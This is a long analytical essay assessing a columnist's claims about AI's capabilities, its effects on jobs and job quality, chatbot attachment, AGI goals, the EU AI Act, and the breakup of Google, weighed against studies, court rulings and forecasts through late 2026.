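The broadest check came from the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre. It tracks how fast the mix of occupations in the American workforce is changing and compares this with earlier periods, such as the spread of the internet. It had found no discernible disruption since the launch of ChatGPT. This is good evidence against a general upheaval, but weaker evidence against Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs, because junior staff are a small part of the workforce and could fare badly without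 much effect on the overall figures.

Olson also cited a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives. Many had laid people off because of what they expected AI to do, but only 2 percent said they had cut jobs because of AI they had already put to use. The survey supports her complaint that executives were acting on rhetoric, though that is little comfort to the workers who lost their jobs.

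Her example of such a decision going wrong was Klarna, a Swedish payments company that moved to replace 700 customer service staff with AI. Quality fell, and in 2025 Klarna had to hire people again. This is also an anecdote, and it is no better a guide to the whole economy than Shumer's story about his friend at a law firm.

The strongest evidence was a randomised trial by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an independent group in Berkeley that measures what AI systems can do and how they affect developers' work. Between February and June 2025, experienced programmers listed real tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, but the programmers believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. This gap strongly supports Olson's preference for measurement over testimony.

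Five days after the news site TribLive ran her column, METR (2026) published an update that made the 19 percent look out of date. The original estimate had a wide confidence interval, from 2 to 39 percent slower. METR had since run a second experiment, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Its results leaned the other way:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
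|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of the same developers, later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits, later trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the newer ranges include the possibility of no effect. But METR thought the estimates were probably too low, because the people who gained most from AI were avoiding the experiment. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too. It concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but that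 its data were "only very weak evidence" of how much.

Olson could not have known about the update, and she said plainly that the trial was from the year before. But AI changes so fast that even a careful study can be out of date by the time a columnist cites it, and the trial she used to answer Shumer measured older tools than the ones he was writing about.

She concluded that AI's impact "will be uneven, gradual and impossible to predict." The last two descriptions are in tension, since "gradual" is itself a prediction. Her conclusion also doesn't distinguish what AI can do from its effect on employment, and the two have since diverged.

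### AI's abilities since February 2026

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the task's length. The 50 percent time horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a five-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that would take a human expert five hours, but it doesn't necessarily work for that long itself.

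Two weeks after Olson's column, Ajeya Cotra of METR admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) to having been too cautious. In January the longest horizon on METR's software tasks was about five hours, and Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, Cotra reports, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure it, so the true figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

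METR then added longer tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had a time horizon of up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and found that the horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

"Uneven" has held up much better. The same report included tasks that require judgment and can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One likely reason is that developers improve models by rewarding correct answers, which is easy in coding and mathematics but much harder where nobody can quickly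 say what a correct answer is.

How much of this carries over into ordinary work is in dispute. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's measure with data that OpenAI and Google had released on how their own staff use AI. For tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, the METR-based estimates of task length were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam lists objections, including that some of the real tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic, which has published less, may be further ahead. The gap is so large that some of it probably remains after allowing for these objections. Olson had asked for this kind of evidence.

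The figures from Anthropic are more dramatic and harder to check. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used the company's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to estimate that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The estimate assumes that each line of code is as good as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help rivals. Olson advises putting evidence before testimony, but readers here have to rely on METR's account of what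 it saw.

Her claim that AI's path is impossible to predict is her weakest. The writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The errors were mostly underestimates. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, expected far too little progress, and AI experts were also too cautious. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

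Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd reckons that anyone who expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. This is awkward for Olson, who had reminded readers that the people making the most viral claims stood to gain the most from them. They did, but they were also closer to the truth about AI's abilities than most of the disinterested forecasters.

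### Jobs

Her position on employment has held up much better. Todd, who is about as bullish on AI as anyone in this debate, had agreed with most forecasters that AI would have no large effects on jobs or economic output by now, and reports that it hasn't.

Call centres are a good place to look for early effects, because chatbots answer routine questions well. Altman once said that customer support jobs would be "totally gone" (Sellers, 2026, *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*). In October 2026 the workforce data company Revelio Labs found that global call centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. In the company's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, headcount was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight (Revelio Labs, *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*). Eight falls in a row after so long without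 any are unlikely to be noise. The decline coincided with the spread of AI chatbots, which makes them a plausible cause but doesn't prove it.

The Philippines, one of the industry's largest centres, shows little sign of this so far. Its outsourcing firms employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, and contact centres and similar businesses added around 60,000 workers that year, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argued that AI was "fueling its expansion" (quoted in Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*). These findings are compatible because Revelio Labs traced the start of the decline to rich countries, and a global total can fall while one low-cost country gains.

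A loss of 5.3 percent in just under three years, in one of the world's most exposed occupations, is substantial, but it is "gradual" and far from "totally gone". In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

None of this disproves the forecasts Olson was criticising, because their deadlines haven't passed. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft's AI division, said in February 2026 that most professional tasks would be automated within 18 months, or by August 2027. Amodei's range of one to five years runs until 2030. AI's abilities have grown much faster than its effect on employment, and Olson's data don't show whether that gap will last or whether employers are just slow to adopt AI. Her own comparison with the dot-com crash allows for a delayed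 effect, since the internet did turn out to be as transformative as people had claimed.

### Worse jobs instead of fewer

By June 2026 the executives were revising their forecasts. Amodei told Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people will do the remaining 10 percent, and that work will expand to fill their time. Altman said he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact. Olson noted that both men's companies were preparing to go public at valuations of around $1 trillion. Their audience now included pension funds and ordinary investors, who might worry about a regulatory backlash, as well as businesses hoping to save on wages.

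The timing is suspicious, but there is an innocent explanation. Olson herself had argued in February that the data showed no wave of job losses, and an honest executive who looked at the same data would have softened a forecast of mass unemployment, with or without a share sale. Amodei had also already made his argument in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, months before his warning about entry-level jobs, so he may have held both views all along.

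In June, Olson mainly argued that both stories leave out the most likely harm, "a quiet degradation of the quality of the jobs that remain." She took many of her examples from *We Are Not Machines*, a book by the Financial Times journalist Sarah O'Connor. Translators who used to write television subtitles now correct an AI's version. Truck drivers oversee self-driving trucks. Amazon warehouse workers who used to walk the aisles to find goods now stand still while robots bring them items and a system tells them which box to use. The work takes less effort but is more intense, lonelier and less creative.

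Olson draws a parallel with Taylorism, named after Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer of the early twentieth century who broke factory work into tiny standard tasks. Output rose and owners grew richer, but workers could no longer use their own judgment, and many hated it enough to strike. Olson argues that efficiency figures measured the increase in output but not what workers lost, and that the same could happen with AI.

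The comparison fits the Amazon warehouse almost exactly, but it fits some of her other examples less well. Zeb Evans, who runs the software company ClickUp, cut nearly a quarter of his staff and wants the rest to manage thousands of AI agents, assigning them work and reviewing it. That may well be tedious, but his employees still make the decisions, at least on paper, even though they no longer make the product themselves. Taylor's factory workers had no one to direct and were left with manual work after he took the decisions away from them.

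As an alternative, Olson cited Buurtzorg, another of O'Connor's cases. The Dutch nonprofit organises home nurses into teams of about a dozen with almost no middle management. The teams decide how to spend their time and can draw on a patient's friends and family, whereas nurses elsewhere may have to follow fixed protocols and account for their minutes with each patient. Costs fell, and patients and staff were happier. The example shows that taking judgment away from workers isn't always cheaper. But it doesn't involve AI, and a nonprofit has less reason than ClickUp to try cutting a quarter of its staff.

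The evidence on job quality is thinner than the evidence on job numbers, and most of it is testimony, which Olson told readers in February to rank below data. This includes O'Connor's profiles and the accounts of outsourcing executives in South Africa, who say AI now takes their call centres' routine calls and leaves human agents with harder problems that take longer (Whitehead (2026), *AI Is Making South African Call-Centre Work Harder, Not Just Fewer*). The executives' accounts support the claim that work is becoming more intense. But handling unusual problems all day is less like working on Taylor's assembly line than handling identical ones, and some agents may prefer it.

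METR's programmers are a partial counterexample. Many of them disliked working without AI so much that they spoiled an experiment to avoid it, and one compared giving it up to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. They were also experienced, worked on their own projects, and chose which tasks to give the AI. The subtitle translators in O'Connor's book had no such choice, and that difference may matter more than the software in determining whether a job gets worse.

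## What she asks of companies and governments

Olson's proposals start from two harms that she thinks AI already causes: bias in models that companies keep secret, and emotional dependence on chatbots.

### The "Stochastic Parrots" affair

In her June 2023 column, Olson emphasised that secrecy makes bias in large language models worse. Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led a Google team that studied the ethics of AI, had written about this bias with the linguist Emily Bender and others in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021). They used "stochastic parrot" to mean a program that strings words together from patterns in its training text, without regard to what the words mean. They warned that text scraped from the internet overrepresents the people who post most, that a model trained on it will pick up those people's prejudices, and that the datasets had grown too big for anyone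 to check properly. Google was working on a language model called LaMDA when the paper came out, and kept it to itself until ChatGPT was released.

Gebru and Mitchell both left Google before the paper appeared, though Olson told Hendrix that Google fired them a few months afterward. Gebru left in December 2020, about three months before publication, after managers told her to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. Google said she had resigned, and she said it had fired her. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security rules. The correct order makes Google look worse in one way, since it was trying to stop a paper that hadn't yet come out.

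Google, Twitter and Microsoft built up ethics teams between 2015 and 2020, and Olson reported that Microsoft and Twitter later dismantled theirs. Alexa Hagerty, an anthropologist affiliated with Cambridge, told her that the companies hired people to raise ethical concerns, but with the message "do not raise the ones we don't like". Researchers who wanted to audit AI systems no longer knew where to go, because the companies had the models and were sharing less about them.

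By late 2024 Olson was hearing less from these critics on social media, though she acknowledged that this might just be her own feed. She told Hendrix about a test of the main models' compliance with the European Union's AI Act, in which companies like Google and Microsoft did badly on fairness. That suggests bias was still a problem after the teams were gone, though it doesn't show that the teams would have solved it.

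### Chatbots designed for attachment

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT with a coy female voice that complimented a man on his hoodie. Olson asked the company what would happen when emotionally vulnerable people became attached to it, but got no answer. In her column, which the Taipei Times reprinted, she suspected a commercial motive, because ChatGPT's user growth was stagnating and a charming voice might keep people coming back. She compared this with Facebook, which had promoted outrageous posts to keep people scrolling.

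Character.ai, an app for chatting with invented personalities, has millions of users, many of them teenagers. Olson (2025) reported in *AI chatbots want you hooked* that most of the teenagers she interviewed used it for several hours a day, and one for as many as seven. She objects to products that companies design to make users attached. She quoted Artem Rodichev, the founder of the chatbot company Ex-Human, who thinks conversational AI should "prioritize emotional engagement" and hopes that by 2030 people will talk to digital humans more often than to real ones. Olson also told Hendrix that chatbots are so agreeable that people who get used to them may find other humans harder to relate to.

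Long hours of use don't prove harm, and a handful of interviews can't show how common such use is. Olson cited a 2022 study which found that people who were lonely or had poor relationships formed the strongest attachments to AI. But loneliness may lead people to chatbots without the chatbots making them lonelier. Mark Zuckerberg is more hopeful. He claims that the average American has fewer than three friends and needs around 15, and that AI could fill some of the gap. Goethe-Institut's *Artificial empathy* presents his argument alongside a lawsuit against Character.ai by a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024. The lawsuit's claims are allegations, but a severe harm can justify precautions even if it is rare.

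Olson favours a precaution called "friction", an idea she took from Tomasz Hollanek, a technology ethicist at Cambridge. Developers would build in pauses, warnings and requests for consent, so that people notice how involved they are becoming. She complained that the AI Act bans manipulation that could cause clear harm but ignores the slow influence of a chatbot that acts as a best friend or lover. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) found a similar gap. The Act's rules on emotion recognition cover only biometric data, such as faces and voices, but companion apps infer emotions from what people type.

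California has since required some friction. SB 243, which the governor signed in October 2025, requires companion apps to remind users they know are minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break, at least every three hours. Olson's later column *Admit it, you're in a relationship with AI* discusses people who consult a chatbot where they would once have asked a friend. A break every three hours would do little for them, since asking for advice takes a few minutes.

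### Narrower goals for AI companies

In a March 2025 column, reprinted by the Taipei Times, Olson asked the labs to give up AGI as their goal. She pointed out that the people racing to build AGI don't agree on what it is. Demis Hassabis described software that performs "at human level", while Sam Altman said AGI would outperform humans and also called it a "weakly defined term". Without an agreed definition, nobody can hold a company to its promise that AGI will cure cancer or make everyone rich. Olson thought a company that believed it had AGI would more likely raise its prices and stop sharing information.

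She proposed targets that anyone could check, such as 30 percent fewer errors in medical diagnosis, a 15 percent improvement in students' mathematics, or a 20 percent cut in carbon emissions from energy grids. Mitchell and a large group of other researchers had just made a similar case in a paper. They argued that AGI's vagueness leads to bad science, and that the people whose lives AGI would change had no part in choosing it as a goal.

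But general ability may be the quickest way to get the specific results Olson wants. Anthropic built Mythos as a general-purpose model, and it still found the attack on HAWK. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, can support either side. It had a narrow target that other scientists could measure, as Olson wants, but it came from a lab that existed to build AGI. Her proposal works better as a way to judge companies' promises than as a plan for research.

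She returned to the theme in November 2026 in *AI agents are a solution looking for a problem* (Olson, 2026). Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only producing text or images. The research firm Gartner had found that fewer than 10 percent of business deployments of agents brought a "robust" return, and that agents worked best on specific jobs such as matching invoices with purchase orders. Olson asked whether cheaper, traditional software could do those jobs, and advised companies to show customers where agents solve real problems. Agents arranged only 504 of the 320 million trips that Uber and Uber Eats handled in the week of Halloween, but low use can have causes other than low demand. Meta's agent Muse, for example, reached 10 million users in about six weeks even though it couldn't access Apple, Amazon or several large banks.

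### Openness, and the tie to Microsoft

Olson also asks companies to show how their models work. In February 2025 she praised the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had built its R1 model with reportedly a fiftieth of the computing power its American rivals used, and had published most of the details. She wrote that OpenAI had promised in 2015 to collaborate freely and share its patents, but had become opaque and "money-hungry" instead.

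Olson noted limits to DeepSeek's openness. Its R1 model is open-weight, so anyone can download the numbers that determine its behaviour, then run or modify it. But a spokesman for the Open Source Initiative, which certifies software licences, told her that DeepSeek hadn't released its training data or the code that processed it. DeepSeek was therefore still withholding what Gebru and Mitchell most wanted outsiders to examine. Olson also conceded that bad actors can misuse open models, but she didn't say how to weigh that against the benefits. This is hard to judge because a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

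She also predicted that cheap open models would turn OpenAI's main product into a commodity. That has only partly come true. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, cites an estimate that China's best models are two months behind America's, which supports her view that OpenAI's technical lead is thin. But OpenAI's valuation in the spring of 2026 suggests investors thought it had something competitors couldn't offer for free.

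In April 2026 Olson advised OpenAI to work more closely with Microsoft. This is awkward for her, because her book *Supremacy* treats that partnership as the way OpenAI lost its independence, and a year earlier she had complained that Altman's lab was becoming "more of a product arm" of Microsoft. Closer ties may well benefit OpenAI's shareholders, since the company needs customers and computing power, but they might not benefit the public, because they would strengthen the corporate control that the book warns about.

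### The AI Act and its delays

Olson wants governments to require the transparency that companies won't volunteer, and the AI Act is the main law she has looked to. In 2024 she called it "quite promising" but vague, and hoped that over the next year and a half standards bodies would spell out how to comply.

The standards were due in April 2025, but by June 2026 the EU had not officially recognised any of them, according to World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind*. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, were to apply from 2 August 2026, as Roccia noted in *A view from Brussels*. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying most of these rules until December 2027 at the latest. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported that governments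 and lawmakers reached a provisional deal in May 2026 to weaken and delay the Act, which critics called caving in to Big Tech. The European Parliament adopted the changes in June.

The delay had a decent practical reason, since companies can hardly follow standards that don't exist. That probably wasn't the only reason, as World Commerce Review cites a Reuters report that the Commission proposed the delay after pressure from large technology companies. People who think the Act goes too far aren't satisfied either. A critic of its demands on high-risk systems wrote in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes were mostly cosmetic and that Brussels had only given itself more time.

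Makers of general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Google, have had duties under the Act since August 2025. The Commission's powers to enforce them were due to begin a year later, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Bridging the Atlantic*. Those powers include demanding documents, evaluating models and ordering a recall. This is close to what Olson asked for in 2023. The delay mainly affected the rules on hiring and lending, where a biased system can keep someone from getting a job or a loan.

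### Breaking up Google

Olson has little faith in fines. When the US Federal Trade Commission fined Meta $5 billion in 2019, Meta's share price rose. She calculated that the six biggest technology companies added $8 trillion in market value in the two years after ChatGPT, and told Hendrix that a fine is "just a cost of doing business". The rise in Meta's share price doesn't prove that fines are ineffective, because shares can rise on a fine if investors had feared a bigger one. But $5 billion is small next to $8 trillion.

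Another weakness of orders to change behaviour is that regulators must keep checking whether the company obeys. So Olson (2024), in *Google’s Breakup Needs an International Tag Team*, urged the United States and the EU to break Google up together. She thought Google could tie up an American order in court for years, and that Europe would look anti-American if it acted alone. She also worried that Google was building its AI model, Gemini, into Android phones, where it could read people's email and add to what the company already knew about them.

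To show that breakups work, she cited the division of AT&T in the 1980s, which led to a wave of innovation. She also cited Microsoft's 2001 agreement to share information about its systems, which helped competitors and start-ups. But Microsoft wasn't broken up, so that example supports the milder kind of remedy she was arguing against.

Judge Amit Mehta chose the milder kind of remedy for Google. In August 2024 he ruled that Google had illegally monopolised search, partly by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default. In September 2025 he refused to order the sale of Chrome or Android, as Techdirt's *Judge Mehta’s Google Antitrust Remedies* recounts. According to a Hoover Institution summary, Google may no longer sign exclusive contracts for Search, Chrome, Assistant or Gemini and must share some of its search data. It may still pay for default placement.

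The think tank ITIF (2025) defended the ruling, arguing that selling Chrome or Android has little to do with the offence, which was about defaults on products like Apple's browser. That is a good legal argument, but Olson is concerned with Google's power in general, and a remedy can fit the offence and still leave most of that power alone. The Stanford law professor Lemley (2025), in *Competition law won’t break up Big Tech*, complained that the order stops only some of the illegal conduct. Semafor objects to a breakup on more practical grounds, arguing that without Google's money, Android would no longer be free to phone makers, cheap phones would cost more, and Apple would become even more dominant.

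Mehta based his reasoning partly on AI start-ups, which he thought were better placed to compete with Google than any search company had been for decades. He hoped that Google wouldn't simply outbid them. The Sling objected that he was imposing real costs on the public for the sake of a "hope". Google has lost ground in AI to OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives Mehta's view some support, but that doesn't mean either company will loosen Google's hold on search.

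A second American judge found in April 2025 that Google also had an illegal monopoly in parts of online advertising technology, according to Platformer's *Google may be on the brink of a breakup*. Olson had hoped the European Commission would call for a breakup in its own advertising case against Google. The Commission fined the company €2.95 billion that September.

### Do the rules slow useful products?

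Technology companies say that the AI Act's complexity and compliance costs will stifle innovation in Europe, as Fortune (2025) reported. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* goes further and argues that the Act and Europe's data protection law will make the continent miss the biggest technological change since the Industrial Revolution. It gives the example of self-driving cars, which it says reduce the risk of accidents, deaths and injuries by 91 percent. If that figure is even roughly right, a rule that keeps such cars off the road for a few years will lead to deaths that could have been prevented. The essay also quotes Gabriele Mazzini, the main author of the Act's first draft, who blamed "alarmism and time pressure" for its faults.

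Olson replies in an October 2025 column that "regulation is no villain in this story" and that Europe's real problem is money. *The Solution to Europe's AI Problem Is Hiding in Plain Sight* describes a 2013 lunch at which DeepMind's founders told an investor that they had turned Google down. The investor told them to take the offer, and they sold within months. Wayve, a British self-driving software company, raised $1 billion in 2024, hardly any of it from Britain or the rest of Europe.

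She wants pension funds to fill the gap. European funds put an average of 0.018 percent of their assets into venture capital, compared with about 2 percent in the United States, and matching the American share would release $236 billion. American funds took more risks after the government clarified in 1979 that they could judge risk across a whole portfolio instead of investment by investment. She admits that Europe would find this harder to copy because each country sets its own pension policy.

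The timing supports her. Bruegel notes that the EU's share of the world's spending on high-tech research fell from 22 percent in 2003 to 18 percent in 2013, well before either law existed. So the laws didn't cause Europe's lag, although they could still make it worse. Pension money would make more of a lab's investors European, but they would still want a return, and that pressure undid the founders' ideals in *Supremacy*.

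### Do they leave out catastrophe?

People who worry about extinction object instead that a law against biased hiring software does nothing to stop a model from helping someone build a biological weapon. California's legislature tried to address that danger in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required companies to take safety measures before training or releasing the most powerful models. Many companies had promised to test their models for such dangers, but no law required it. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) contrasted the bill with other state efforts, which dealt with misinformation, abuse and discrimination. The governor vetoed the bill, but California passed a narrower transparency law the following year.

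Olson argues in her June 2023 column that scrutiny today builds the skills to prevent a disaster later. Only some of those skills carry over. Someone who audits a lending model for racial bias learns how to get data out of a reluctant company and how to test a system that its makers don't fully understand, but not how to judge whether a model's advice on viruses is dangerous. Legal access carries over much better, because the Commission can use the same power to demand documents whether it is investigating a model's bias or its help with weapons.

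The companies themselves now ask for rules on the most advanced models. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the proposals of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found a variety of ideas "without clear rules". In September 2026 six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that it lets the companies decide how much oversight they get. Reuters reported in December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

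Outside auditors are a step towards what Olson asked for in 2023, but a company that hires its own auditor can limit what the auditor sees or publishes. Anthropic may have had good reasons for redacting parts of METR's assessment that autumn, but the arrangement was voluntary, so no outsider could overrule the company.
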